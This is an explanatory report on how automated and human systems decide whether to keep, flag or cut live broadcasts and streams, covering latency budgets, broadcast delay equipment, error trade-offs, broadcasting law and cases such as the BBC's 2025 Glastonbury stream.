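# How AI systems decide whether to keep, flag or cut live broadcasts and streams

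## What has to be decided, and how much time there is

Live moderation means deciding, while an event is still going on, whether its pictures and sound should reach an audience. In a television control room, people do this by eye and ear. On platforms such as Twitch, TikTok and YouTube, where anyone with a phone can broadcast, software does much of it. Models score sampled frames, transcribed speech and chat messages, and some systems then have a language model compare the results with a written policy. The operator (the broadcaster or platform) can keep the content, flag it, or cut it so that it stops reaching the audience. Flagged content still runs, but with a mark or a restriction, such as a warning label or the loss of advertising income.

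In September 2026 a Twitch streamer read aloud a chat message containing the N-word before she caught herself. *Streamer Bonnie Apologizes After Appearing to Say N-Word While Reading Chat Comment* (Elibert, 2026) reports that she said she was ending the stream, changed her mind, apologised several times and carried on. A moderation system monitoring the audio could have kept the stream up, treating the word as a slip in reading. It could have flagged the stream, which might have held back the channel's income while somebody reviewed the case. Or it could have cut the stream while the host was already apologising. The word takes less than half a second to say, so any of these decisions could easily have come after the audience had heard it.

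### From camera to screen

Whether a system could have kept the word from viewers depends on the route between her microphone and their speakers. *Low Latency Streaming* (2025), a white paper from CDN Alliance, the trade body for content delivery networks (companies whose servers hold copies of video close to viewers), divides that route into three stages. In the source stage, the camera captures the picture, an encoder compresses it, and the streamer's connection uploads it to the platform. In the transmission stage, the platform's servers convert the stream into several sizes and qualities and package it for sending. In the delivery stage, the network sends it to the player on the viewer's device. The player stores some video before showing it so that a brief connection problem doesn't freeze the picture. YouTube's *Understand live streaming latency* identifies this stored video as the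 main source of delay.

An operator can check a stream at several points. A small model on the streamer's own device can check each frame first, but the streamer controls that device. Checks more commonly run on the server that receives the upload. *Architecting Real-Time Moderation for Live Video*, by the software vendor Stream, recommends splitting the signal there, with one copy going straight to viewers and the other to the moderation models, so that a slow model never delays the video. The server can also run quick checks on each piece of video and publish it only once it passes. A broadcaster can do the equivalent by checking the control room's output before it goes to the transmitters.

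Checks can also happen later, as the video is delivered to viewers. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (Freeman, 2025) describes and tests a system in which a server or a volunteer viewer's device receives each short group of frames before the viewers who have asked for filtering. The relay releases the group to those viewers only if the checking device finds nothing objectionable and sends back an approval. Otherwise, the relay skips the group and playback resumes with the next acceptable one. With one-second groups, the filtered viewer ran between 994 and 1,005 milliseconds behind the checking device. The check was a simple detector of flashing lights and everything ran on one local machine, so the figure reflects the delay from holding video until approval, but not the time a difficult judgement would take. A model that takes longer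 to analyse a group than the group takes to play falls further behind with every group.

### How far behind the audience already is

Delivery latency is the time the technology takes to get an event onto a viewer's screen. Deliberate delay is extra time an operator adds so that a person or a model can check the content before it reaches the audience.

Video calls have the least latency. The IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, puts them in a class with latency targets far below one second. O'Reilly's *The State of Video* explains that people can hardly hold a spoken conversation when the delay is longer than a fraction of a second. Stream quotes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds for delivery by WebRTC, the technology behind most such calls. *PDStream* (2025), a paper on interactive video, divides the total latency into encoding, a wait in the sending queue, the trip across the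 network, a buffer that smooths out uneven arrival, and decoding. Only the buffer resembles spare time, and it is on the receiver's device.

Streaming to a large audience usually relies on HLS or DASH, two formats that split the video into short files, which the player fetches one after another. Their low-latency versions cut the delay to a few seconds. Stream gives 2 to 6 seconds for low-latency HLS, CDN Alliance puts its "low latency" class at 3 to 12 seconds for the delivery leg, and the IETF sets the upper limit at 10 seconds from camera to screen. Definitions of "ultra-low latency" also differ. It means under one second to the IETF, one to three seconds to CDN Alliance, and under five seconds for most viewers in YouTube's settings menu.

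Ordinary platform streaming has a longer delay. O'Reilly puts it at 15 to 60 seconds for YouTube Live. CDN Alliance gives 30 to 45 seconds as the typical end-to-end delay for HLS and DASH, and the IETF puts this class of streaming at 10 seconds to a few minutes.

Television also reaches viewers late. For Stats Perform's *2026 Super Bowl* (2026), testers inside the stadium and elsewhere took 71 measurements against a synchronised clock at moments such as the kickoffs. TV Technology's *Study*, a news report on the results, lists average delays of 19 seconds for viewers with an antenna, 38 for cable, and 48 to 62 for the main streaming services. These times run from field to screen, so they include any deliberate delay the broadcaster added. Viewers of the same service could be anywhere from 3 to 126 seconds apart, depending on the service. A check that finishes before the average viewer sees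 the footage may therefore still be too late for those with the shortest delay, while a late cut can spare people who are far behind.

### When a check costs the viewer nothing

A check that finishes within the delivery latency adds no delay, because the video would have been in transit anyway. The operator can use only part of that latency, since some of it passes before the video reaches the server and some after the video leaves for the viewer's player.

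In an invented but plausible example, a viewer sees the event six seconds late. The upload takes the first second and the player's buffer the last three, so the server has two seconds to check each piece of video without adding delay. If the check takes seven seconds, the operator can either delay the stream by another five seconds for everybody or let it go out and act when the result arrives. In the second case, viewers see five seconds of the forbidden content if their players go on showing what they have stored, or two seconds if the app can make the player discard its buffer. That reduction may be worthwhile for a fight or a naked body, but a single spoken word would be heard either way.

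When video reaches viewers as fast as it does in a video call, there is almost no time to check it before they see it. The company Stream describes a moderation set-up on Amazon's live video service in which the image model answers in under half a second and the notification arrives about two seconds after the frame. If delivery takes 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, the viewer has seen the frame more than a second before the notification arrives. A faster model alone would not close this gap, because most of the two seconds is spent outside the model.

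So every second that engineers cut from delivery leaves one second less for checking, and they are under commercial pressure to cut. Stats Perform also surveyed 1,000 American football fans, of whom 83% said they would be likely to switch platforms at once if their stream ran late. Stats Perform has an interest in that answer because it promotes low-latency streaming, and fans of live sport are probably the least patient audience. Concerts are different, according to O'Reilly, because a lag of 30 seconds bothers hardly anyone until a friend in the hall starts sending messages. An operator might therefore have half a minute to spare on a concert and none on a chat show with callers, regardless of what is likely to go wrong on either. YouTube always runs streams from a webcam or phone in its setting for interactivity and offers no alternative.

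### One feed or thousands

A broadcaster has one programme on air and a room full of people whose job is to watch it, but unwanted material still gets through. On 21 November 2026, during a live special of the BBC's dance contest *Strictly Come Dancing*, a recording of sex noises, apparently coming from the audience, was heard while a judge was speaking. The BBC apologised the same evening, as Robinson (2026) reports in *BBC apologises for 'any offence caused' by Strictly prank disruption*. Recognising such a sound takes no judgement, but to keep it off air someone has to cut the right microphone within whatever delay the programme has.

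Platforms face a different problem because they carry so many streams at once. The streaming site Kick carried 15.61 million hours of streams in the first quarter of 2026, according to Net Influencer's *Livestreaming viewership grows across platforms in Q1 2026*. That averages about 7,200 live streams at any moment over the quarter's 2,160 hours. Even if one person could follow ten at once, Kick would need about 720 people watching at all hours. TikTok is far larger. More than 100 million of its users went live in 2024, according to a company figure that Freeman cites.

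At that size, software has to make most of the decisions. Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* reports that TikTok suspended 42.8 million live sessions worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, up from 32.2 million the quarter before. That is more than five suspensions every second. In the first quarter of 2026, IT-Online reports, TikTok also took action on 58.2 million sessions under its rules on earning money from live streams. That total includes warnings and the withdrawal of earnings, which this report calls flags.

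A broadcaster can have a person make each decision, and a delay on its single feed will cover every surprise in the programme. On a platform, the software escalates a few cases to a stronger model or a human reviewer, and people see no others. How well the remaining cases are handled depends on how often the software is wrong, and on whether it wrongly cuts streams or wrongly leaves them up.

### Two ways of being wrong

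A system can make a wrong cut, which stops content that the rules allow, or a miss, which lets through content that they forbid. Most systems score each clip, the short stretch of a stream that a model judges at one time, and take a given action when the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Raising the threshold for cutting a stream reduces wrong cuts but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

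The invented counts below are for 10,000 clips, of which 100 break the rules. The system cuts whenever the score passes the threshold.

| Threshold | Violations cut | Misses | Wrong cuts | Allowed clips kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 9,780 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 9,890 | 86% | 60% |

Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are right. At the lower threshold, 80 of the 200 alarms are right, so precision is 40%. Recall is the share of real violations that the system catches, which is 80 out of 100 at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes nearly all the wrong cuts but doubles the number of missed violations.

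Stream points out that accuracy, the share of all clips a system handles correctly, is a poor guide because almost everything on a platform is harmless. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every harmful clip, yet it would be right about 99% of these clips, compared with 98.6% for the system at the lower threshold.

Error rates that look tiny for one clip also add up over a broadcast. At the stricter threshold, the system wrongly cuts about one allowed clip in a thousand. A two-hour stream contains 1,440 five-second clips, so if the errors fell evenly, a streamer who broke no rule could expect one or two wrong cuts. In practice errors cluster, so some channels get many and most get none.

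Platforms' published figures tend to cover only one kind of error. TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. The 97.6% is close to a precision figure, so it doesn't count violations the system missed. It also combines live streams with videos, advertisements and comments. If TikTok's live suspensions were as reliable as the rest, the remaining 2.4% would amount to roughly a million wrongly suspended sessions in the last quarter of 2025. Live decisions could well be less reliable, since the system has less time to make them, but the combined figure doesn't show whether they are.

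### Hard to detect, or disputed

Counting errors this way assumes that somebody can tell, for every clip, whether it broke the rules. Sometimes this is difficult only because the evidence is poor. Elibert writes that when the September clip of the Twitch streamer spread, it revived an older accusation that she had used the same slur on stream before. Her defenders argued that she had said "new guy" in the earlier clip. Content like this is hard to detect, but a cleaner recording or a better speech model would help show which she said.

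The September clip is a case of disputed meaning, where informed viewers agree on what was said or shown but disagree on what it meant or whether it was acceptable. She admitted the word and called it a mistake. Another streamer, Zoyle, did not think she had meant to use it but still would not excuse it. A perfect transcript would not settle that argument. Both difficulties can also occur in one clip. If a better recording of the older one proved the accusers right, people could then argue about what she had meant by it.

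An operator has to treat the two differently. More time or a stronger model can help with the muffled word. With the word read aloud from chat, whether the system made an error depends on how the operator wrote the rule. For the same clip and the same model score, keeping the stream up is a miss if the rule forbids any utterance of the slur, while cutting it is a mistake if the rule exempts words that a streamer reads out by accident. The extra seconds would have captured her apology, which is evidence of what she intended, but that evidence is useful only if the rule takes intention into account.

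## Setting a delay before the event

When delivery latency leaves too little time for a check, the operator can add a delay. The operator has to do this before anything goes wrong, because words can't be taken back once viewers have heard them. Radio and television stations have done this for decades, and operators who want software to check a stream before viewers see it face the same choices.

### How the buffer works

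A delay unit records the programme as it arrives and plays it out some seconds later. Engineers call the stored stretch the buffer. Someone listens to the programme as it arrives and can remove anything the audience shouldn't hear before it plays out.

Eventide's *BD600+ Broadcast Profanity Delay Operator's Manual* (2017), written for a radio delay unit, explains the delay by comparing the buffer to a tape recorder. One head records the studio's sound on a moving tape, and another head further along plays it to the transmitter. The distance between the heads sets the length of the delay. The BD600+ has a factory setting of eight seconds. Stations in the 1950s used real tape. By the late 1970s engineers could use digital memory instead, and *A 6.4-Second Digital Delay Line, Uniquely Designed for Broadcast Obscenity Policing* (Factor, 1978) presented a digital unit for radio.

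When the operator presses the dump button, the unit deletes the most recent four seconds of audio. Listeners hear the older audio still in the buffer, then the broadcast skips to whatever the microphone picks up next, with no silence or bleep in between.

Each dump uses up some of the delay. One press on an eight-second buffer leaves four seconds, and a second press straight afterwards leaves none, so the station is live and unprotected. The unit then rebuilds the delay by playing the programme slightly slower than it arrives, without changing its pitch. Going from zero to eight seconds takes about two minutes at a slowdown of about 7%. The dump button lights up again once the buffer holds a preset safe amount, four seconds by default, and stations can wire the unit to keep phone callers off air until then. A station that expects repeated trouble can buy a longer buffer. Eventide's *BD600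 Broadcast Delay*, the product page for an earlier version, gives the example of an 80-second buffer with eight-second dumps, which allows ten presses in a row.

Starting a delay in the middle of a programme is awkward because the station has to fill the extra seconds. It can stretch the sound gradually, or play a jingle or a news bulletin while the buffer builds up.

Television units usually cover the offending seconds without changing the timing, so the delay doesn't have to be rebuilt. Evertz's *PROGUARD Live UHD/3G/HD Broadcast Delay System Quick Start Guide* (2021) describes a system that can delay a programme by up to 30 seconds. For as long as the operator holds down a button, the system blurs the picture, replaces it with a graphic or another clip, or mutes the sound. Because operators press the button slightly late, the station can also set a reaction time of one to five seconds,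 and the unit starts the cover that much earlier.

An older design, described in Evertz's *HDSD9545DLY-PRO Profanity Bypass Delay System Instruction Manual* (2011), delays the main programme and a "safe" feed by the same amount. The safe feed is generally a wide shot of the same scene. One button switches between the two, and viewers may not notice the edit.

### Customary lengths and what changed them

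Eventide's BD600 offers delays of four, six, eight, twelve or more seconds, but not the proverbial seven. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that radio and television stations usually allowed themselves "several seconds" to edit out bad language. CBS used a five-second delay that covered only the sound.

That gap became obvious on 1 February 2004, when Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume during the Super Bowl halftime show on CBS, exposing her breast. For the Grammy Awards a week later, CBS extended its delay from five seconds to five minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Super Bowl Fallout Still Shaking Things Up*, and gave its censors a machine that could edit pictures as well. TV Technology's *Grammy Get Flash-Proofed* explains that five minutes give editors time to cut out the offending footage, then stretch the rest to fit or pad the next commercial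 break. The same article reports that the cable channel TNT planned a seven-second delay for a basketball game that month, after the player Shaquille O'Neal had sworn in a live interview.

CBS shortened its five-minute delay to between five and ten seconds for the 2005 Grammys. A spokesman said the 2004 show had contained nothing to edit out, Today reported. ABC kept its five-second delay for the Oscars. Both delays now covered pictures as well as sound, and CBS was using delays on all its live entertainment, including the finales of *Survivor*.

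The Super Bowl was not the only reason networks adopted delays. Next TV's *Sexy Halftime Stunt Has Affiliates Fuming* notes that ABC had begun negotiating its Oscars delay with the Academy before the game, after swearing at awards shows on rival networks had angered Washington. The halftime show does seem to have led networks to start delaying pictures as well as sound, and that change seems to have lasted. A longer delay does not guarantee a better result, as the two hours between the ceremony and the broadcast were not enough at the 2026 BAFTA film awards.

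### A delay that came too late

In September 2012 Fox News was showing a car chase in Arizona live when the driver stopped, got out and died on camera. Next TV's *Fox News Channel's Shep Smith Apologizes for Accidentally Airing Live Suicide* reports that the presenter, Shepard Smith, explained on air that producers had switched on a delay when the man pulled over. This in effect rewound the picture by five seconds, which was why Smith had stopped talking for about ten. The producers then failed to cut to a commercial in time.

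Fox's head of news, Michael Clemente, called this a "severe human error" and said the network had taken every precaution. Al Tompkins, who teaches broadcast journalism, disagreed in an article for Poynter (2012). He pointed out that Fox could have recorded the chase and shown parts of it afterwards, or not shown it at all. Tompkins had used video delays and found them tricky, so he advised producers to practise with them. He also suggested pulling back to a very wide shot as soon as a scene gets tense, which limits the harm if the cut comes late.

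That last suggestion matters most, I think the evidence shows, because it does not depend on anyone's reflexes.

Fox switched on the delay only after the man had stopped and left the car. A wide shot at that point would have protected viewers even if no producer hit the button within five seconds.

### The law behind the button

US law holds stations responsible for what they broadcast, and a delay helps protect them, though the law does not require one. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, bars indecent and profane material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., when children are most likely to be in the audience. Courts have held that the Constitution protects indecent speech, so the FCC can restrict its hours but cannot ban it. Obscene material is not protected, and stations may not air it at any time. When ABC was considering a delay for the Oscars in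 2004, Today reported that it could help shield the network from penalties.

The FCC's *Annual Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties To Reflect Inflation* (2025) sets the maximum indecency fine at $508,373 for each violation, about eight times the limit for most other broadcasting offences, and at $4,692,668 for a continuing one. These limits still apply in 2026, but the fines are now harder to collect. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T* that the commission's fines are not binding orders, as Radio Ink's *White House Freezes FCC Penalties at 2025 Levels* (2026) explains, so a company that refuses to pay can insist on a jury trial. The indecency rules also don't cover cable channels or internet streams. Fox News, a cable channel, used a delay in 2012 even though it could not be fined for indecency.

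Ofcom, the British regulator, bars the most offensive language on television before the 9 p.m. watershed. It reserves statutory sanctions for broadcasters that breach its Broadcasting Code deliberately, seriously or repeatedly (Ofcom, 2013), and it judges each case on its circumstances (Ofcom, *Offensive language on radio*). A live accident therefore need not bring a penalty, and the broadcaster's response can matter. Channel 4's *Producers Handbook* requires the presenter to apologise for pre-watershed strong language at the earliest opportunity. If the presenter doesn't, an announcer must do so straight after the programme.

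British libel law can be a reason not to use a delay. It gives broadcasters of live programmes a defence if they had no effective control over the person speaking. A producer who had several seconds and a dump button may find it harder to argue that they lacked control, and Channel 4 tells its editors to consider the point with a lawyer before they agree to a delay.

China's 2016 rules on live-streaming services require platforms to have the technical means to block a stream immediately. This duty doesn't include a delay, so a platform can comply even if viewers see everything up to the block. Regulators have also urged platforms to review content and detect vulgar behaviour by technical means, during a campaign against group livestreams, in which teams of hosts take turns to perform, according to China Daily's *Over 7,200 livestream rooms punished by national cyberspace body* (2026). Of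 the more than 7,200 rooms punished, more than 2,200 received severe penalties.

### Assessing the risk beforehand

Whether a programme needs a delay, and how long, depends on who will appear and what they might do. Channel 4 has its editors refer difficult guests and subjects to a senior editor in advance, and brief contributors, including bands, on the language they may use. Its lawyers decide whether one of them should watch the programme or stay reachable by phone. An editor must attend every live broadcast apart from sport and phone-in quizzes. If the programme will run on a delay, the editor must make sure the team has enough time and people to edit during the delay.

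Tompkins starts from the worst outcome and asks whether the station is prepared to air it. In a car chase, a death is foreseeable. He cites an FBI bulletin that found one in every 100 high-speed pursuits ended in a death. At that rate, a channel showing two chases a month could expect one to end in a death about every four years, although not necessarily on camera. Tompkins also asks whether children will be watching, and whether the technicians know the newsroom's standards well enough to decide when no editor is available.

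The kind of trouble then suggests the kind of delay. The pairings below are a judgement drawn from these practices.

| Event | Foreseeable trouble | What the decision takes | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio phone-in | A caller swears | Hearing one word | About eight seconds; callers stay off air while the buffer refills |
| Awards show | Swearing, nudity, a political outburst | A glance for the first two, an agreed rule for the third | Five to ten seconds on sound and pictures; a safe camera |
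| Police chase | Someone dies | Noticing the danger early | A delay from the start; a wide shot once the car stops |
| Interview about an alleged crime | Libel | Legal judgement | A lawyer watching; recording in advance if the risk is high |

A delay of a few seconds helps a great deal with phone-ins but very little with libel, and it helps only if someone has chosen to use it. Mixmag's *BBC will no longer broadcast "high risk" performances following Glastonbury fallout* reports that the BBC judged it could stream acts it rated high-risk at Glastonbury in 2025 with on-screen warnings and "without the need for a delay", a decision it later regretted.

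A platform cannot brief thousands of strangers before they go live, but it has information on each channel's record, category and usual audience, and could use it to delay only the riskiest streams.

### Where seven seconds go

Suppose a guest says a forbidden word on a programme with a seven-second delay, and software has to spot it before a person decides what to do. The times below are assumptions. The three seconds for reaction are in the middle of the range Evertz offers, and the two seconds for the software match the notification time in the set-up Stream described.

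| Step | Takes | Time since the word began |
|---|---|---|
| A one-second audio clip fills up | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Transcription turns the clip into text | 0.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Classification compares the text with the rules | 0.3 s | 2.0 s |
| The operator sees the alarm, decides and presses | 3.0 s | 5.0 s |
| The equipment switches | 0.5 s | 5.5 s |
| Unused | 1.5 s | 7.0 s |

The time available runs from the beginning of the word, because that part leaves the buffer first. If the word straddles two clips, the software may need another second, which would leave half a second to spare. If the word falls within one clip but the operator takes five seconds instead of three, the cut comes half a second too late. A five-second delay, like the one Fox used, would be too short even if the operator took three seconds.

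An operator who is already listening does better without the software. They hear the word by 0.5 seconds, press at 3.5 and finish at 4.0. In a control room, software is therefore most useful as a backup for when the operator's attention slips. On a platform, where usually nobody is listening, the steps have to happen one after another. Without a person, the process would take 2.5 seconds and leave 4.5 for hearing the rest of the sentence, but nobody would check the software's mistakes.

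If the dump is too short, the audience can hear the word even when the operator is quick enough and the delay is long enough. With Eventide's default, a press five seconds after the word began removes only the last four seconds, so the word stays in the buffer and is broadcast. A six-second dump would remove the word but leave one second in the buffer. At Eventide's rebuilding speed, the station would then wait about 45 seconds for the buffer to reach the safe amount of four seconds.

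Longer remarks are even harder to cut in time. With a seven-second delay, an operator who hears a six-second defamatory sentence to the end has one second left to cut it before its beginning airs. Eventide therefore advises stations to base the safe amount on the operator's ability and the complexity of the speech they expect.

### The case against delay

A delay is most disruptive when the audience takes part. Radio phone-ins avoid the problem because the caller talks to the host over an undelayed phone line, and only the listeners are behind. Streamers who answer written chat cannot avoid it this way, because their viewers are reacting to the delayed video. If delivery takes four seconds and the platform adds seven, viewers comment on what happened eleven seconds earlier, then wait another eleven seconds to see the streamer react.

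A delay makes news less immediate, which can matter for safety. Tompkins defends live radio coverage of chases because drivers nearby may need it, and he thought live television coverage was justified in 1995 when a gunman seized a school bus with 15 children aboard near Miami. A seven-second delay would rarely change what a driver does, though, and television often already reaches viewers much later than that. The objection is stronger for delays of several minutes, which could leave a station reporting an emergency after its rivals and witnesses with phones.

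Even a short delay can draw the objection that it is censorship. In 2004, Blogcritics reported that Frank Pierson, the Academy's president, had called ABC's five-second Oscars delay "a form of censorship". He objected that it let a network representative decide what viewers heard, though he did not mean direct government control. The Blogcritics writer thought the five-minute delay had produced a "sterile" Grammys. CBS said it had removed nothing, but the delay could still have had that effect if performers held back because they knew about it. They may also have held back because they had just watched a week of outrage over the Super Bowl.

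Pressure on a network can also influence the person who decides whether to cut a broadcast. PBS News' *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a lawyer for ABC asked a federal judge to stop an early FCC review of its broadcast licences. The lawyer argued that the review was already chilling editorial decisions weeks before the midterm elections. This is one side's argument in a lawsuit and does not concern broadcast delays, but a network that fears for its licence has a reason to cut too much, and a delay lets it do so before the material airs.

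Joe Roth, who produced the 2004 Oscars, answered Pierson by promising that the delay would remove profanity but leave political statements alone. That rule is clear when a winner only swears or only makes a political speech. When a winner swears in the middle of a political speech, the operator has about three seconds to decide whether to treat it as profanity or as a political statement, unless someone has written a rule for that case beforehand.

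## Writing rules for content whose meaning is disputed

A producer could quickly write a rule for a winner who swears during a speech, such as muting the swear word and letting the rest run, because people agree on which word to mute. Rules for a chant, gesture or joke whose meaning is disputed are harder to write because the producer must also decide whose interpretation to use.

### What the disagreement is about

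Disputes over meaning take several forms, and a rule that handles one of them sensibly can be useless for another.

People can understand the same slogan or chant differently because of their histories. Some hear "From the river to the sea" as a call for the end of Israel, and others hear it as support for a Palestinian state. The rule has to specify whether a widely shared hostile reading is enough to cut a broadcast or stream, or whether the words themselves must threaten somebody.

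An outstretched arm may be a Nazi salute or a clumsy wave, and the gesture itself has no words to check. Whoever writes a rule against the salute has to decide whether a gesture that only looks like one breaks the rule.

Whether a slur should be allowed depends largely on who says it and why. Some groups have reclaimed slurs used against them, and journalists and streamers sometimes read a slur aloud from a document or a chat window. An exemption for quotation is fairly easy to apply, since the surrounding words usually show that somebody is quoting. An exemption for members of the targeted group is harder, because the operator has to know whether the speaker belongs to it. Software that guessed race or sexuality from a face or a voice would often be wrong, and many streamers would object to it even when it was right.

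Intent matters less when speech is involuntary, as when a guest with Tourette's syndrome shouted a racial slur at the 2026 BAFTA film awards. A tic expresses no opinion, so the dispute is about whether viewers should have to hear the word.

Satire works only if the audience recognizes it. A comedian playing a bigot looks the same as a real bigot in a transcript, and a viewer who joins halfway through the sketch has little more context.

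News programmes also show disputed material to condemn it or to explain the dispute. A bulletin that replays an offensive chant contains the same sound as the original broadcast, so a rule based only on sound would cut both.

### Glastonbury, June 2025

Before the BBC streamed the 2025 Glastonbury music festival on iPlayer, its online service, its team assessed the acts. Tim Davie, then the BBC's director general, described the result to MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The team rated seven acts as high risk and put only one, the Irish rap group Kneecap, in a stricter category that ruled out a live showing. Prosecutors had charged a member of Kneecap with a terrorism offence, accusing him of holding up a flag in support of Hezbollah at a concert. The other high-risk acts could go out live with warnings and no delay, and staff could pull the stream if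 necessary.

One of those acts was Bob Vylan, a punk-rap duo from London, who played the West Holts stage on the afternoon of Saturday 28 June. During the set the singer, Bobby Vylan, talked about a former boss at a record company who "would talk about his support for Israel". He described the man in very abusive terms and swore about "Zionists". Later he led the crowd in chanting "Death, death to the IDF" (Israel Defence Forces) and used the slogans "From the river to the sea" and "Free, free Palestine". According to The Quietus' *BBC will not Broadcast Performances Deemed ‘High Risk’ after Glastonbury*, a backdrop behind him contrasted the United Nations' use of the word "genocide" with the BBC's use of "conflict", so cutting the feed would also have cut off criticism of the BBC.

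Michigan Public's *After Glastonbury, Bob Vylan faces U.K. criminal investigation and U.S. visa revocation* reports that the BBC put up a warning about "very strong and discriminatory" language within seconds of the chant. In a later statement quoted by Mixmag, the BBC said that staff escalated several issues during the performance, that warnings appeared twice, and that the editorial team decided not to cut the feed. Davie heard what had happened at about five o'clock, after the set had ended, and ordered that the recording not be made available on demand, as it normally would be after a live showing.

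The BBC first said, according to the industry news site IBC, that the warning had followed its editorial guidelines, but that with hindsight the team should have pulled the stream. Within days, by 3 July, the BBC was calling its decision to keep streaming an error. Its chairman called it "unquestionably an error of judgement", and its head of music stepped aside temporarily.

The band, however, said they were not for the death of Jews, Arabs or any other group, but for "the dismantling of a violent military machine". DW's *Music industry faces censorship after Bob Vylan controversy* (2025) reports that the singer told a concert audience in Greece that they hated the bombing of hospitals and the shooting of children, and were not generally hateful people. The American rapper Chuck D defended them, arguing that people who wish death on a country mean an end to imperialism, not the death of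 its people. Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the chants "appalling hate speech".

### What the complaints unit decided

The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit considered four complaints about the stream. It upheld them on harm and offence but found no breach of the rules on inciting crime or on impartiality. The unit reasoned that coverage of a music festival does not have to meet the same standard of impartiality as the news.

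The BBC's Executive Complaints Unit considered each slogan separately. It found that "Free Palestine" and "From the river to the sea" could simply express support for a Palestinian state and did not by themselves threaten violence. "Death, death to the IDF" was "clearly more problematic", but it targeted an institution not defined by ethnicity or religion. According to Jewish News' *BBC's Executive Complaints Unit*, most of the unit's condemnation fell on the earlier tirade about the record company boss. The unit thought the tirade evoked a stereotype about Jewish influence in entertainment, "whether intended or not", and affected how the later chant came across. The singer had said "Zionists" rather than "Jews", but the unit saw "very little difference in this instance". It concluded that people could fairly call the set as a whole antisemitic.

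This reasoning is hard to apply in any system that scores one clip at a time, because the verdict did not rest on any single chant. Judging the chant required knowing about the tirade before it. The tirade was over when the chant began, so a person or system could have taken it into account without any extra delay.

The ruling also gives reason to doubt Davie's explanation of what went wrong. He told MPs that experienced staff "read it as harm and offence" when, in his view, it was plainly an antisemitic broadcast, and he promised training in recognising such content. But the complaints unit also upheld the complaints under harm and offence, and the warning on the day already used the word "discriminatory". The staff seem to have noticed roughly what the unit did, but they lacked a rule for when such content is too serious for a warning alone. The BBC also promised more detailed guidance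 on when to withdraw a live stream, IBC reports, and that may do more good than the training.

Ofcom had received 257 complaints about the band's appearance by 23 July, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2025). In a later bulletin, Ofcom (2026) lists one complaint about the online stream that it declined to pursue after the BBC's own ruling. In July 2026 the band announced legal action against the BBC for "placing labels upon us" that they said did not fit, according to Stereogum's *Bob Vylan Sue BBC For Defamation* (2026). They had already sued the Irish broadcaster RTÉ for describing the chants as anti-Semitic. An operator that publishes its interpretation of a disputed moment can face a legal claim over that interpretation as well as over the broadcast.

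### The ban that followed

After the festival, the BBC announced that it would no longer broadcast or stream live any music performance it rated high risk in advance, and that it would keep editorial policy advisers on site at major festivals. In September, Davie described the first change differently, telling MPs that the BBC would now put a high-risk act "on delay". With a short delay, viewers would still see the band that evening, while a ban on live coverage could mean they see an edited recording later or nothing at all.

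Music trade bodies called the changes "arbitrary and disproportionate", according to Arab News' *Music trade bodies concerned about BBC’s changes to airing live performances* (2025), and the head of the Featured Artists Coalition warned that they could "curtail artistic freedom". The objection has some force because the BBC rates acts before they perform, so the rating depends on reputation, and political acts are the most likely to have one. Under the new policy, no act on the 2025 high-risk list would have been shown live, although the BBC's apology concerned only one of them.

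However, the BBC had tried the milder measure, and its staff had failed to use it properly. Which side is right depends partly on whether a precise rule for cutting, with a short delay, could have protected viewers without keeping anyone off the live stream. The BBC did not try that combination before announcing the ban.

Performers seem to respond to precise rules. DW reports that at a London concert on 9 July, Bobby Vylan stopped the audience from starting the chant about the IDF, telling them that every other chant was apparently fine but this one would get him in trouble. He led "Free, free Palestine" instead. This is good evidence of caution under pressure, and the band's supporters would call it evidence of censorship, but it also shows a performer working out what was allowed and keeping to it.

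### Whose reading counts

A rule for disputed content has to specify which standard to apply. Five standards are in common use, and they would have led the BBC's team to different conclusions.

Under a rule based on the speaker's intent, the team would consider what the band meant. If they took the band's account at face value, they would keep the stream up, perhaps with a warning about language. But the band gave that account after the set, and speakers have every reason to describe their words mildly once there is an outcry. Intent is still the right question for a court, and a column in The Irish Times (2025) noted that the criminal case would depend on what the singer intended or believed might happen. Nation.Cymru's *No further action to be taken into Bob Vylan's Glastonbury set* (2025) reports that police interviewed a man in his mid-thirties in November and closed the case on 23 December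 for lack of evidence. The investigation took almost six months and established only that the police did not expect a conviction. During a live broadcast, intent is more useful when the evidence is immediate, as when a streamer reads out a word and gasps.

Going by the majority would have narrowly favoured a cut. Two days after the set, YouGov (2025) asked 4,401 British adults whether broadcasters had been right or wrong to continue showing it. It appears that 52% answered "wrong", 30% answered "right" and 19% were unsure. YouGov described the chants as "anti-Israel" and did not mention the warnings, so the poll does not show how many people would have accepted a flag. Staff also cannot poll the public during a live set, so they have to guess what a majority will think, and people tend to guess that others agree with them.

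The targeted group's reading often gets priority because that group bears most of the harm. The BBC apologised "in particular" to the Jewish community, and one MP told Davie that Jewish festival-goers had felt the need to set up a safe space. By this standard the team would probably have cut the stream. But the operator first has to decide who the target is, and that was disputed in this case. The band said it was an army, and the complaints unit agreed about the chant taken alone but not about the set as a whole. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so a rule needs a way to find out what they think beyond asking whichever organisation is easiest to reach. Palestinians and their supporters have a stake too, since a cut would have removed slogans that many of them regard as a plea for Palestinian freedom.

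A narrower way to judge likely consequences is to ask whether the broadcast would make violence more likely. The complaints unit thought it would not, because at a festival such chanting is "primarily an invitation to endorse a particular attitude". *The Face* magazine asked more bluntly whether anyone believed that an average festival-goer would fly to Israel and attack a soldier. The Conservative politician Stuart Andrew said the chant did cross the line into incitement. One MP on the committee raised a broader consequence, saying that antisemitic incidents rise when such things are broadcast. If so, the test would be quite different, but she offered no figures, and a rise in incidents is hard to attribute to one broadcast. A rule based on likely consequences should therefore state which consequences it covers.

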